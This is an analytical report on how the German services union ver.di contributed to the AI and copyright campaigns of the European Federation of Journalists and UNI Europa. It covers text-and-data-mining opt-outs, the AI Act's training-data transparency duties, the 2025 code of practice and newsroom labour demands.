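# ver.di's part in the AI campaigns of UNI Europa and the European Federation of Journalists

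## ver.di, its European federations and what it wants from AI rules

ver.di (Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft, "united services union") is Germany's trade union for service workers. It came into being in 2001, when five unions merged. One of them was the media union IG Medien, which is why an organisation of nurses, bus drivers and bank clerks also has journalists, film crews, musicians and visual artists among its members. These members have a particular interest in artificial intelligence, because companies train AI systems on the kind of texts, images and recordings they make, and because some of their clients now use such systems in their place.

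Much of the law on AI is EU law, and a German union usually approaches the EU through a European federation. The two that matter most for ver.di's media and culture members are the European Federation of Journalists (EFJ), which unites journalists' unions and associations, and UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions. Both campaign on AI, but ver.di's membership in them is a poor guide to how much it contributed to those campaigns, since a federation can sign a text that some of its members did not draft or even discuss.

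### Members and memberships

ver.di has about 1.8 million members, of whom more than 30,000 belong to its group for media, journalism and film. Both figures come from ver.di's *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Förderung europäischer audiovisueller Werke* (2026), a submission on a German draft law that would oblige media services such as streaming platforms to invest in European productions. The group thus makes up roughly one member in sixty. Artists, writers and musicians belong to a separate arts and culture group, for which the submission has no figure.

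Journalists in ver.di have their own union, the dju (Deutsche Journalistinnen- und Journalisten-Union), which belongs to the EFJ. The DJV (Deutscher Journalisten-Verband), the other large German journalists' organisation, also belongs to the EFJ but is independent of ver.di. A German position in the EFJ may therefore come from either organisation or both.

The other route runs through UNI Global Union, a worldwide federation of service workers' unions whose regional body is UNI Europa. *First collective agreement on the use of AI in film and TV* (2025), UNI Global Union's notice about a German agreement for film actors, calls ver.di a "UNI affiliate". The federation's media, entertainment and arts sector is UNI MEI. According to UNI Europa's *Media, Entertainment & Arts*, the sector's European region represents over 70 unions and guilds, whose members include technicians, screenwriters and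 film directors.

Actors and musicians have their own international federations, FIA and FIM, which also lobby in Brussels. No ver.di section is confirmed as a member of either. GDBA, a separate union for artistic staff at German theatres, lists FIA among its memberships. miz's *training and profession*, a directory of German music institutions, includes ver.di's music section, but having musicians as members does not prove that ver.di belongs to FIM. A position of FIA or FIM can therefore count as ver.di's only where ver.di also signed it.

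### The copyright rules in dispute

To train a large model, a developer first copies web pages, using software called a crawler to fetch and store them. Under European copyright law, anyone who copies a protected work needs either the rightsholder's permission or a statutory exception. AI developers rely on the exception for text and data mining, which the EU introduced across its member states with the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

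Article 3 of the directive covers universities, libraries, museums and similar bodies that mine works for scientific research. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial AI companies. Both articles require lawful access to the works. Rightsholders cannot opt out of mining under Article 3. Under Article 4, miners may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, and the article does not provide for payment to rightsholders. Rightsholders can opt out of Article 4 by expressly reserving this use in an appropriate manner, which for works on the open internet means in a machine-readable form.

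The EU passed its copyright directive three years before ChatGPT appeared, and people still argue over whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models. ver.di took the creators' side early. In autumn 2023 its media magazine, Menschen Machen Medien, published *#krassmedial KI im Journalismus* (2023), an issue devoted to AI. The editorial complains that technology companies earn a great deal from their tools without paying the authors whose works went into them, and quotes ver.di's view that this is not in the spirit of the directive. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, counts against the argument that Article 4's exception has no bearing on training, because its copyright rules oblige AI companies to respect opt-outs under Article 4. That duty would make little sense if the article were irrelevant to training.

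Those rules are in Article 53 of the AI Act and apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where that helps. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following a European Commission template. Both duties took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Creators' organisations fought hard over the drafting of the July 2025 code of practice, which sets out how providers can meet the copyright duty.

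### One article in a training set

Suppose a freelance journalist sells a report to a regional newspaper, which puts it on its website without a paywall. Nobody has opted out, and an AI company's crawler copies the page. If Article 4 covers the training, the copying is lawful, and the company does not have to ask the journalist for permission, pay them or tell them.

If the page carried a valid opt-out, the same copying for commercial training would infringe copyright unless the company obtained a licence. A freelance can hardly use this right alone, because the reservation has to be machine-readable, typically in a file or metadata on the newspaper's site, which the newspaper runs. If the journalist sold exclusive rights, the decision may belong to the publisher. The publisher may also license its archive to an AI company, and whether the journalist receives any of that money depends on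 the contract. Copies of the report on other sites may carry no reservation. An opt-out declared today does not affect a model trained last year, and a university mining the report for research under Article 3 can disregard it.

The published summary is even less useful to this author. Under the Commission's template, providers list the internet domains that supplied the most web content, generally the top tenth by volume. The journalist might find the newspaper's domain there. But the list has no titles or authors, so it would not show whether the company had copied the report on rents, and a small site, such as the journalist's own, need not appear. The journalist would have a reason to ask further questions, and perhaps the beginnings of a lawsuit, but no proof of copying. Article 53 also gives authors no right to payment from the provider. The Commission's AI Office supervises whether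 providers meet their obligations.

### What ver.di asks for

ver.di's most detailed demands on these points are in ver.di's *Gute Arbeit in der Kultur stärken*, a leaflet from its arts and culture group with six demands on generative AI. The leaflet's file name points to 1 September 2023, when the AI Act was still under negotiation.

For AI training, ver.di wants an opt-in rule under which companies could use works for text and data mining only if the creators had actively released them. It considers the existing opt-out ineffective in practice. Under an opt-in, companies could no longer use the Leipzig journalist's work just because the journalist hadn't objected, as Article 4 allows. ver.di asks for the same rule for personal data from online shopping and social media, with payment for every use.

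ver.di also wants authors to share in the money that companies make with models built on their works. It proposes to handle this through collecting societies, by analogy with the German device levy, a flat charge on products such as copiers and storage media that compensates authors for private copying. The analogy does not fit easily with the opt-in, because a device levy pays authors for copying they cannot forbid, whereas an opt-in would let them forbid it. The two could be combined, for instance by letting collecting societies license only the works of authors who have agreed, but the leaflet does not explain how. The difference matters for any comparison with the European federations, because "consent" and "fair pay" can lead to quite different laws.

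ver.di's demand for disclosure goes further than the AI Act does. Makers of the underlying models should disclose their training data whenever these contain copyrighted works or personal data, so that creators can trace the use of their own works. A list of large domains would not meet that standard.

ver.di wants AI products labelled so that audiences can tell them from human work. Labels would also serve a legal purpose, since without them an AI product might gain copyright protection it is not entitled to, and collecting societies and arts funders would not know what they were paying for. ver.di does not object to artists who use AI as a tool. It argues that whoever gives a work its concrete form should keep the copyright, and that clients should not be able to dictate which technical aids a creator uses. Article 50 of the AI Act also sets labelling rules but, unlike ver.di's leaflet,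 makes an exception for text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and someone bears editorial responsibility.

The rest of the leaflet is mostly about work. ver.di fears that creative jobs will shrink to repairing what a machine has produced, such as translators correcting machine translations, authors reworking stilted dialogue in computer games, and digital artists finishing generated images. It warns that such work is monotonous and that clients may pay less for correcting a text than for writing one. As remedies, it proposes works agreements and collective agreements on the use of AI. It says employers should tell staff and freelances where and why they use AI, involve them from the start when handing tasks over to it, and offer training. Its other points include a certification system for AI software in which creators take part, public arts funding to counter falling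 prices, and attention to energy use.

A German employer and ver.di can sign a collective agreement on AI without EU involvement, but only the EU can grant ver.di's central copyright demand, the opt-in. Article 4 obliges every member state to provide the exception, so the German parliament could not replace the opt-out on its own. ver.di therefore needs allies beyond Germany, although in the leaflet it calls on "politics" in general to create the legal basis, without naming the EU.

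ver.di's newest statements lean towards the workplace. In October 2026 the dju's managing director, Danica Bensmail, said that publishers should use AI only to the extent that newsroom and publisher have bindingly agreed. The occasion, as Menschen Machen Medien's *Grenzen der KI im Journalismus* (2026) relates, was in part the DuMont publishing house's decision to close a company in Cologne that had supplied local pages to the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* and other papers. More than 50 jobs were to go, and according to media reports AI played a part in the decision. Bensmail added that managements which override existing agreements on AI devalue journalistic work.

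The following month ver.di's chair, Frank Werneke, called for more independence from manufacturers in the United States and China, and for European cloud services that neither country's government can access. He made these demands, which address a subject the 2023 leaflet does not cover, in an interview with the Funke newspapers reported in *KI verändert die Arbeitswelt rasant* (Marks, 2026). He also called for Europe to develop its own AI, according to a report by the news agency dts that Unternehmen-Heute published as *Verdi-Chef will eigene europäische KI-Entwicklung*. In that report, Werneke described a continuous loss of jobs to AI at banks, insurers, telecommunications and IT companies and call centres, but left open whether retirements would offset it. ver.di wants to prevent dismissals that result from AI, and wants rules requiring that a human always make the important decisions,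 for example in personnel matters. Werneke also saw a benefit in handing repetitive tasks to AI. The agency report does not mention copyright.

Concern about who owns the technology had already come up at ver.di's 2023 summer academy on AI and journalism, where the sociologist Florian Butollo argued that a few internet companies with the data, computing power and cloud infrastructure were shaping AI before anyone regulated it. By 2026 the chair had turned a related point into a public demand. That demand may conflict with the opt-in, because a European developer would also need training data and would have to seek consent for it. The extent of the conflict would depend largely on whether foreign companies selling in Europe had to do the same.

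A week after the interview, on 10 November 2026, ver.di and Fraunhofer IAO, a research institute for work and organisation, presented a joint position paper with ten guiding theses. *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026) gives its aim as designing work that combines the technology's possibilities with employees' interests. The cooperation fits the workplace side of ver.di's programme, but it is a German project, and there is no evidence that ver.di took the theses to a European federation.

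### Three grades of evidence

Some European texts on AI are more firmly connected with ver.di than others. This section uses "authorship" for cases where a text, or a report of it, names ver.di or the dju as author, signatory or negotiating party. The German film agreement is one example, since UNI Global Union names ver.di as one of the unions that negotiated it.

ver.di's membership in a federation that acted is weaker evidence that ver.di itself was involved. When UNI Europa signs a letter to the Commission and ver.di's name is not on it, ver.di may have pressed for the letter, gone along with it or had no part in it.

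When two texts ask for the same thing, that is very little evidence that one influenced the other. For example, ver.di demanded the disclosure of training data in a leaflet apparently from September 2023, and the AI Act now includes a duty that goes some way in that direction. But the European Parliament had already voted for a public summary of copyrighted training data in June of that year. The cover of Menschen Machen Medien's *Vor dem Rennen ist nach dem Rennen* (2026) announced an article on the "digital omnibus", the Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws. This doesn't show that ver.di lobbied on the package, because a union magazine can report on it without the union having taken any position to Brussels.

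## How the journalists' federation decides its AI policy, and ver.di's share in it

The EFJ names the organisation that tabled each resolution above the text, so authorship is easier to check than in most European lobbying. The German organisation named on AI resolutions is the DJV. The dju also tables motions, but those that can be identified as its own concern abusive lawsuits and cuts at a public broadcaster.

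### From a motion to a lobbying position

The EFJ has 75 member unions and associations in 45 countries, according to Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Any member with voting rights can propose a motion, as can the Steering Committee, the elected board that leads the federation between meetings. According to the extract from the federation's rules on the EFJ's *Resolutions* page, a member's motion must reach the committee at least a month before the General Meeting, and the other members must have it at least two weeks before. If another union proposes a motion on AI, the dju may therefore have only two weeks to decide whether to support it or ask for changes.

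The delegates then vote. The General Meeting adopts resolutions and elects the Steering Committee every three years, and Annual Meetings adopt resolutions in the years between. A resolution usually ends with an instruction to the committee, for example to lobby the European Commission or a national government. The committee largely decides how to carry out the instruction, and it can also adopt its own position papers.

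Expert groups help with the detail. The Authors' Rights Expert Group, which the EFJ shares with the International Federation of Journalists (IFJ), is made up of journalists and lawyers who watch for new threats to authors' rights and advise unions, according to the EFJ's *Authors' Rights*. A second group works on labour rights and collective bargaining. The EFJ also lobbies through its general secretary, Ricardo Gutiérrez, who advised the rapporteur of an opinion on journalists' labour rights by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body through which employers, unions and other groups advise the EU. His name is on the title page of the EESC's *Labour rights for journalists and media professionals as a safeguard for independence* (2026).

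A member can also get the federation to act without tabling a motion. When the dju learned that Ringier Axel Springer planned to cut almost 12% of its staff in Poland, the EFJ joined the dju, the DJV and unions in Poland and Switzerland in calling on the owners to drop the plan. The EFJ's *Labour Rights* credits the figures to the dju. Such influence is recorded only if the federation mentions its source, so the list of motions gives a minimum of what the dju contributes.

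### What the delegates demanded in 2024

The French trade union confederation CFDT and the DJV tabled a detailed resolution on AI in newsrooms for the Annual Meeting in Prishtina on 23 and 24 May 2024. The delegates adopted it, and the EFJ (2024) published it with the meeting's other adopted texts. The delegates noted that newsrooms had long used simple AI, for instance to capture sports results, and that more and more media companies now wanted systems that could produce articles and broadcast reports at lower cost. They feared job cuts, errors and uniform news, and called for European legislation negotiated with all creators, including musicians and photographers. The demands came too late to change the AI Act, because the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments vote, had given it final approval two days before the meeting opened. They could still affect how the EU applied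 the act, or a later reform of copyright.

The first group of demands concerns ethics. Newsrooms should use AI-generated material only after a journalist has checked it and found it suitable. Every media outlet should negotiate an agreement on AI, publish it on its website and set up a joint monitoring committee that includes union representatives. The committee would receive figures on the use of AI and could decide to reverse it. ver.di had asked employers to inform staff about AI and involve them from the start, which is a weaker right than a say in whether AI remains in use.

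Outlets would also have to disclose when AI had generated or manipulated journalistic content, unless it had only assisted, and to disclose if in doubt. For text, this is stricter than the AI Act, which exempts human-reviewed text. A newsroom that checked everything, as the delegates wanted, could use that exemption for nearly all its machine-written articles. The delegates also asked for protection of sources, rules against the use of AI in propaganda by public authorities, companies and parties, and stricter platform liability. On liability, they argued that under press law the offence is publishing an article, not writing it.

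On working conditions, the delegates declared that AI must not lead to job cuts in newsrooms, and that any time it saves should go into investigation, reporting and debate among colleagues, or into reducing overwork. They asked for training, and for the EU to record how AI affects the number of journalists. A resolution cannot protect anyone from dismissal, and journalists who have won such protection did so under national law. On 15 September 2026, a court in Créteil, near Paris, partly suspended a plan by the press group Infopro Digital to dismiss journalists in favour of AI. According to the EFJ's *Artificial Intelligence*, the plan threatened 19 jobs, and the EFJ called the decision historic.

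One of the demands on working conditions fits badly with ver.di's leaflet. The delegates wanted human professionals, whether journalists, translators, sound engineers or graphic designers, to edit all AI-generated content before publication. This would keep people in the process, but as editors of machine output, which is the kind of work ver.di had warned against. The two positions are compatible if these professionals still do original work for most of the day and earn a proper rate for the editing. The resolution has no provision on rates for editing.

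### Licences, payment and consent

The third group of demands, on authors' rights, is the most relevant to ver.di's central copyright demand, the opt-in. The delegates wanted the EU to replace the text and data mining exception with a licensing model. They also wanted journalists and other authors to receive proportionate payment when their content has been used to train AI. The payment would come through a collective management organisation (in Germany, a collecting society), which licenses the works of many authors at once, collects the fees and distributes them.

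Under the resolution's proposal, the AI company that copied the freelance journalist's report on rents would need a licence, and the journalist would receive a share of the fee without having to find out about the copying or negotiate with anyone. The share could be very small, since it would depend on the total fee and on how the society divides it among thousands of authors. The resolution leaves open whether the journalist could refuse. Some licensing systems let authors decide whether to take part, while in others the society may license everybody's work and authors can at most withdraw theirs.

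ver.di was clear on that question, because its opt-in would make the author's agreement a condition of any use. The EFJ's delegates were readier to compromise. If the mining exception stayed, they would settle for an opt-out that was "practicable, simple and effective". Both organisations wanted payment for authors and a role for collecting societies, and both wanted developers to disclose much more about their training data. The delegates asked for a detailed public record of the content used. When the Commission published its template for training summaries in July 2025, the EFJ criticised it as falling short of the transparency it had repeatedly called for.

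The evidence links the DJV to the resolution through authorship, but links ver.di to it only through similar content and the dju's membership in the federation whose delegates adopted it. ver.di's leaflet is apparently some eight months older than the resolution. ver.di had also argued its case in Berlin, where its negotiator Matthias von Fintel was one of five experts at a discussion on AI and the media in the German parliament's culture and media committee two months before the Prishtina meeting, according to the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 53. Sitzung* (2024). The DJV's representatives could easily have known ver.di's demands. But they could have thought of collecting societies without ver.di, since these have paid German journalists for secondary uses of their work for decades, and the difference over consent suggests that the DJV did not simply borrow ver.di's position.

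### Motions from the dju and the DJV

At the Annual Meeting in Ankara on 18 and 19 June 2026, the DJV again co-tabled a text on AI, this time with the Italian journalists' federation FNSI. It concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In the EFJ's *Resolutions and statements* (2026), the two organisations argue that readers who find their answer in the summary no longer visit the newspaper it came from, so the paper loses advertising revenue. They cite estimates of up to 40% fewer clicks and suggest that the feature may breach the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The delegates committed the Steering Committee and all members to campaign for stronger regulation, starting with an end to the platforms' "liability privilege", the rule that a platform is generally not liable for illegal content from its users until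 it knows about it.

The resolution that the DJV co-tabled in 2024 already called for stricter platform liability, and in 2026 this became the main demand. It is an odd remedy for lost clicks, because abolishing the liability privilege for other people's content would neither bring readers back nor pay journalists. It is also doubtful that the privilege covers Google's overviews, since Google produces them itself. Abolishing it would matter more for false or defamatory posts on social media.

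The Steering Committee proposed a broader text on the power of large technology companies. It draws on an August 2025 report in which Amnesty International argued that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were extending their dominance to generative AI. The delegates told the committee to gather knowledge on the subject for members and, if it saw the need, to advise staff to leave American platforms. Five months later, ver.di's chair made demands with a similar aim, but they concerned cloud services and a European AI industry. The only connection between the two sets of demands is a worry that many people in Europe shared by then.

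The dju sponsored at least three motions in Ankara. It submitted one with the DJV on the EU directive against SLAPPs, lawsuits that wealthy plaintiffs bring to intimidate critics. Many governments were drafting laws that covered only cross-border cases, although 91.5% of such suits are domestic, according to the motion. The dju and the DJV also joined Greek and Cypriot unions in a motion opposing the closure of the Greek service of Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster. The dju also submitted a motion alone, calling for the Steering Committee to urge the German government to reverse budget cuts across Deutsche Welle and cover the cost of staff pay rises.

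The dju thus knows how to use the procedure and works with the DJV without difficulty. Its absence from the AI texts of 2024 and 2026 probably has a more ordinary explanation. For example, the two German members may divide the work between them, or the dju may prefer to settle AI in collective agreements, but neither organisation has said so publicly.

There is no evidence of an AI motion from the dju at the 2023 and 2025 meetings either, though there is less evidence to go on. In The Hague in May 2023, 62 delegates from 41 organisations adopted 18 resolutions and five statements. The account of the meeting in EFJ (2023) is about journalists' safety and war reporting. In Budapest in June 2025, the delegates adopted 35 texts, and the EFJ's account focuses on solidarity with journalists in Gaza and the West Bank. Neither account mentions AI, but each describes only a few of the texts, so the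 dju may have submitted an AI motion.

### Seats on the committee and in the expert groups

A union can also shape policy through the people it nominates. In 2019 the dju put forward Joachim Kreibich for the Steering Committee. According to the EFJ's *SC candidate 2019* (2019), Kreibich was a staff journalist at a regional daily, had sat on the dju's federal board since 2001, had chaired EFJ meetings several times and was a vice-president of the IFJ from 2016. The dju thus had an experienced representative in the federation, but his candidacy predates the dispute over generative AI, and his programme was about strong unions and decent conditions for employed and freelance journalists.

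Nobody from ver.di stood for the EFJ's steering committee in 2025. The only German on the published list of candidates was Andrea Roth of the DJV (EFJ, 2025). The delegates in Budapest elected a president, a vice-president and seven of the eleven candidates for the remaining seats, for a three-year term. SafeJournalists' *Chair of AJK Elected to the Steering Committee* reports that Roth was among them. The DJV, but not ver.di, therefore had a vote when the committee adopted the federation's position on AI that autumn.

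The dju's role in the expert groups is harder to judge because the EFJ lists members without naming their unions. Lars Hansen in the authors' rights group and Peter Freitag in the labour rights group may represent the dju. Even if they do, that would show only that the dju had a chance to comment on drafts about AI.

### The position paper of September 2025

On 30 September 2025 in Brussels, the Steering Committee adopted its position paper on AI and the future of journalism. The EFJ published it in English, French, Croatian and German, and stressed six points in its announcement. Several of them carry over from the 2024 resolution: human control over what newsrooms publish, labels on AI-generated content, and use of AI in line with journalistic ethics, including the protection of sources.

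The EFJ now says journalists must give "express consent" before anyone trains an AI system on their work, and must receive credit and proportionate payment. In 2024 the delegates had asked for licences and payment, with a better opt-out as a fallback. The new consent requirement is much closer to the opt-in that ver.di had demanded two years earlier. Credit will be hard to give for training itself, because a model's answer can seldom be traced to one article, but an AI search tool that draws on a particular report could name its author.

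The committee also wanted newsroom investment in AI to benefit all journalists, including freelances and those in local media, and wanted training to continue. Another new concern was that AI systems may favour a few media sources in their training and answers, and so reduce the variety of news people see. Finally, the committee called for journalists' organisations to have a role in governing AI through social dialogue, the formal talks between unions and employers at EU level. The six points included neither the 2024 demand that AI must not lead to job cuts nor payment through collecting societies.

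The EFJ's move towards consent would be the best candidate for ver.di's influence if there were any sign of how it came about. All that is known is that ver.di and the federation it belongs to made similar demands. By 2025 many creators' organisations were calling for consent, and the committee could have taken the idea from any of them.

Five weeks after the committee adopted the paper, ver.di brought its experience with AI to the EFJ. According to the EFJ's *SUJ* (2025), von Fintel presented ver.di's collective agreement for the German film industry at a workshop in Copenhagen on 6 and 7 November 2025 and hoped that it could be replicated in the media industry. The EFJ presented its new position at the same event. Von Fintel's presentation is firm evidence that ver.di took part in the federation's work on AI, but it came too late to have shaped the paper, and it concerned bargaining with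 employers.

### Copyright lobbying without a specialist

The delegates in Prishtina also adopted a resolution about the EFJ's own weakness in copyright lobbying, which the Danish Union of Journalists had tabled with the support of the Authors' Rights Expert Group. From 2003 to 2020 the EFJ and the IFJ jointly employed an authors' rights officer. Afterwards the IFJ still gave the expert group administrative support, but the EFJ had nobody whose job was to follow copyright legislation and work with allied organisations in Brussels. The Danish union thought the EFJ could not serve its members effectively this way, and asked for a dedicated officer, "or officers, or part of an officer".

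The resolution was partly a response to AI. In April 2024, participants at a copyright conference in Namur, hosted by the Belgian presidency of the Council, had outlined possible revisions of EU law. The Danish union expected the AI Act and Article 4 together to require new rules. The delegates urged the Steering Committee to find ways of increasing its capacity, but did not oblige it to hire anyone and provided no money. At the same meeting, the EFJ called for an end to the mining exception and acknowledged that it had too few staff to campaign for this. In Budapest a year later, the members agreed to raise their fees, which Gutiérrez said would allow more services for those who needed them. It is unclear whether any of the extra money pays for work on authors' rights.

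The legislative opening that the Danish union expected has come closer. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Its members considered existing copyright law insufficient and thought it unclear how the 2019 directive applies to AI training, according to the European Parliament's *Le droit d'auteur et l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026). The EFJ welcomed the vote as a first step. The resolution does not change the law, because only the Commission can propose a new directive. Parliament and the Council would then have to negotiate it, probably over several years. ver.di's opt-in would have to get through the same negotiations, and a federation without a copyright specialist would find it hard to follow every amendment.

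## The joint statements on the AI Act and creators' rights

While the EU was writing the AI Act and the rules for applying it, the EFJ, which has no copyright specialist of its own, repeatedly signed letters alongside organisations that have one. The EFJ and UNI MEI, the media and arts sector of the world federation to which ver.di belongs, both signed five joint statements between September 2023 and July 2025. Neither ver.di nor the dju signed any of them, so ver.di's only link with these texts is through membership. The absence of a national union does not indicate that it disagreed, since almost all the signatories are European or worldwide bodies.

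### Thirteen organisations and the AI Act

The first statement came out on 26 September 2023, as Parliament, the Council and the Commission entered the last of the trilogues, the closed talks in which they settle the wording of a law. The EFJ's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act* (2023) has thirteen signatories, including FIA, FIM and associations of literary translators, composers, screenwriters and film directors. They asked for informed consent and fair payment whenever a developer trains AI on their members' works or personal data. They argued that consent depends on transparency. Parliament had already proposed some disclosure of training data, and the signatories wanted it to cover every protected work and all personal data. They also wanted visible or audible labels on AI-generated content, without a broad exemption for creative or satirical works.

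ver.di's leaflet, apparently about three weeks older, makes much the same demands, down to the inclusion of personal data, but its opt-in is stricter. The statement asked for accessible means "to give or withhold authorisation", which a well-designed opt-out might provide.

Creators' organisations appealed to the negotiators again in the final round, when Spain held the Council presidency. CIAM's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act*, published by an international council of songwriters and composers, speaks for creative professions including journalists, but gives no basis for crediting the appeal to ver.di. The appeal's supporters wanted AI companies to keep records of the protected works they used and to prove that they had trained their systems lawfully. They opposed a proposal to let the makers of large models regulate themselves. They also asked the negotiators to keep Article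 4 of the copyright directive out of the act, arguing that the legitimacy of its opt-out in this field was still unproven.

The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the creators got part of what they wanted. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, but they need not prove that the training was lawful, and the act refers to Article 4 after all. For evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes, the act requires only a disclosure that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

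On 25 April 2024, four weeks before the Council's final vote, the same thirteen organisations (listed in Cineuropa's *Les organisations professionnelles publient une déclaration commune sur l'intelligence artificielle générative*) tried to limit the damage from that reference in their *Joint Statement on Generative Artifical Intelligence and the EU AI Act*. They welcomed the act but called it a "temporary fix". They argued that it mentions the mining exception without extending it, and that lawmakers did not have generative models in mind when they wrote the exception. They also cited the three-step test, an international rule that allows copyright exceptions only in certain special cases, and only if they neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. In their view, an exception that let companies copy songs or articles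 to generate competing ones would hardly pass this test.

The April statement also deals with contracts within the creative industries. Authors and performers usually transfer their rights to a publisher or producer, under contracts written before AI training was an issue. The thirteen signatories wanted creators to be able to refuse such training even after transferring their rights, and to have a say in how publishers and producers use the opt-out. They also asked for payment both for training and for the content that models later generate. The statement produced no new law, since the Commission's next task was to apply the AI Act.

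### A letter that ver.di signed

ver.di had by then addressed the EU under its own name. On 19 April 2023, five months before the first of the federations' statements, 42 German associations and unions, ver.di among them, wrote to the EU institutions about the draft AI Act. They did so through the Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German creators' organisations. The letter asked for rules covering generative AI from development to use, and for providers of the underlying models to be liable for what these produce. This is authorship, although ver.di shared it with 41 others. Parliament voted for transparency rules on such models two months later, but the German letter was one of many appeals it received, and the liability demand failed.

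The alliance's later position differs from ver.di's. *Generative KI* (2025), which Richly wrote for the Initiative Urheberrecht, maintains that the mining exception does not cover AI training and asks lawmakers to say so. But as long as most lawyers disagree, the alliance wants an opt-out that works in every creative sector. It is also willing to consider a statutory licence, under which collecting societies would collect payments for uses that authors had not individually approved. Richly reports that some associations object to such schemes because they would give AI companies legal certainty and authors too little money. ver.di's demand for an opt-in therefore meets some resistance among its German allies before any European federation has to take a position.

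### The fight over the code of practice

Independent experts wrote the code of practice for the Commission's AI Office in several drafts, on which creators' organisations and AI companies could comment. After the second draft, 15 organisations of authors and performers complained to the two commissioners responsible, Henna Virkkunen and Glenn Micallef. Their letter of 17 February 2025, published as the EFJ's *AI Code of Practice* (2025), has mostly the same signatories as the earlier statements. Three new signatories represent collecting societies for performers, visual artists and audiovisual authors.

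The 15 organisations objected that the draft turned legal obligations into promises of "reasonable and proportionate efforts". For websites known for piracy, it only encouraged providers to take the problem into account. It also relaxed some of the performance indicators for small companies, which the organisations considered a trap because a small provider that infringes copyright is as liable as any other.

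Their most technical complaint concerned robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The draft favoured this method of opting out over others. It is cheap and simple for a newspaper publisher, but it does little for the freelance journalist with the report on rents, who does not run the newspaper's site. A notice embedded in the work itself, such as in a photograph's metadata, would be copied along with it.

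The third draft of the code did not satisfy them either. On 28 March 2025, 39 organisations published a *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), which concluded that "no Code would be better". In their reading, providers no longer had to disclose whether and how they respected opt-outs, and had to do even less to check data sets bought or downloaded from others for infringing copies. Rightsholders could complain to a provider, but the draft did not specify what the provider then had to do. Meyer (2025) reports in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* that the Commission called the code a compromise and said it would examine the final draft before deciding on it.

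### An alliance with publishers and producers

Most of the new signatories of the March statement come from the business side of the creative industries: newspaper, magazine and book publishers, film producers, record companies and news agencies. The EFJ had already joined three associations of press publishers in an open letter to "the new European Commission", published as *European-wide open letter on AI and press protection*. The letter protested against AI systems that turn journalism into cheap imitations without permission or payment.

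Some of these associations' member companies employ ver.di's members or buy their work. The companies and the unions need many of the same things from an AI law. Neither publishers nor journalists can sue over copying they cannot detect, and an opt-out protects neither group if crawlers ignore it. Publishers and record companies also bring money, lawyers and political contacts that creators' organisations lack.

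Their interests diverge over who may authorise an AI company to use a work and who is paid for it. The creators' statement of April 2024 explicitly said that authors should keep a say after transferring their rights. The broader coalition of March 2025 called for "prior authorisation" without specifying whose, and the open letter asked for payment to "the rightsholders". If a journalist has sold exclusive rights, both demands could be met with the publisher alone giving the authorisation and receiving the payment. Stronger opt-outs would also improve the publisher's bargaining position, because an AI company that cannot freely copy an archive has to buy access to it.

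Such deals already exist. Richly writes that specialist publishers such as Wolters Kluwer license content to AI providers without asking their authors or sharing the income with them. Richly's overview of pending cases also includes lawsuits by the DJV "(and ver.di)" against the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large Munich newspaper. The EFJ was campaigning in Brussels beside newspaper publishers while its German members were in dispute with one at home. The two positions are compatible, since unions often lobby with employers for an industry and then bargain with them over its income. The joint texts support ver.di's demand for disclosure, but they leave the bargaining to others and do nothing to secure the individual author's consent.

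### What the final code and template delivered

The Commission published the finished code on 10 July 2025 and the template for training summaries two weeks later. The creators had made some progress since the third draft, mainly on opt-outs and piracy.

| What the coalition wanted | What the final texts require |
|---|---|
| Recognition of opt-outs other than robots.txt | Providers follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols, if these are official standards or in wide use |
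| No training on pirated works | Crawlers respect paywalls and avoid sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have found to infringe persistently on a commercial scale |
| Checks on data sets from third parties | The code contains no specific measure |
| A complaints procedure with consequences | Providers name a contact point and handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time |
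| Disclosure of how providers respect opt-outs | The template asks for a description of the measures taken |
| A detailed account of the works used | Providers list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, or fewer if they are small companies |

The creators' clearest defeat is in the last row, but the Commission had legal grounds for asking only for domains. A recital of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that guides its interpretation, describes the summary as broad in scope "instead of technically detailed" and says the Commission should take account of trade secrets. Providers regard the precise composition of their training data as a trade secret. Small companies also get a simpler version to keep the cost in proportion to their size. Creators could reasonably reply that the same recital says the summary should help rightsholders enforce their rights, which a domain list seldom does.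 Still, a work-by-work register would have been hard to reconcile with the recital's wording on technical detail, so the creators had already lost much of this argument in the 2023 negotiations.

The code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

On 30 July, 40 organisations rejected the whole package, including the Commission's guidelines on which companies count as providers. *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the record companies' federation, calls the result "a missed opportunity" and a betrayal of the act's objectives. The signatories, again including the EFJ, UNI MEI, FIA and FIM, asked the Commission to revisit the texts and enforce Article 53 in earnest. They also asked Parliament and the member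 states to challenge how the Commission had run the process. The providers' duties took effect three days later.

In its reply, *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the EFJ names the DJV as a German partner and says the two together "strongly advocated for maximum transparency". The DJV's managing director, Hanna Möllers, accused the AI Office of giving authors "stones instead of bread". The DJV's part in the EFJ's lobbying on the training summary is therefore documented, but there is no record that ver.di took part.

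### 2026: the dispute returns to copyright law

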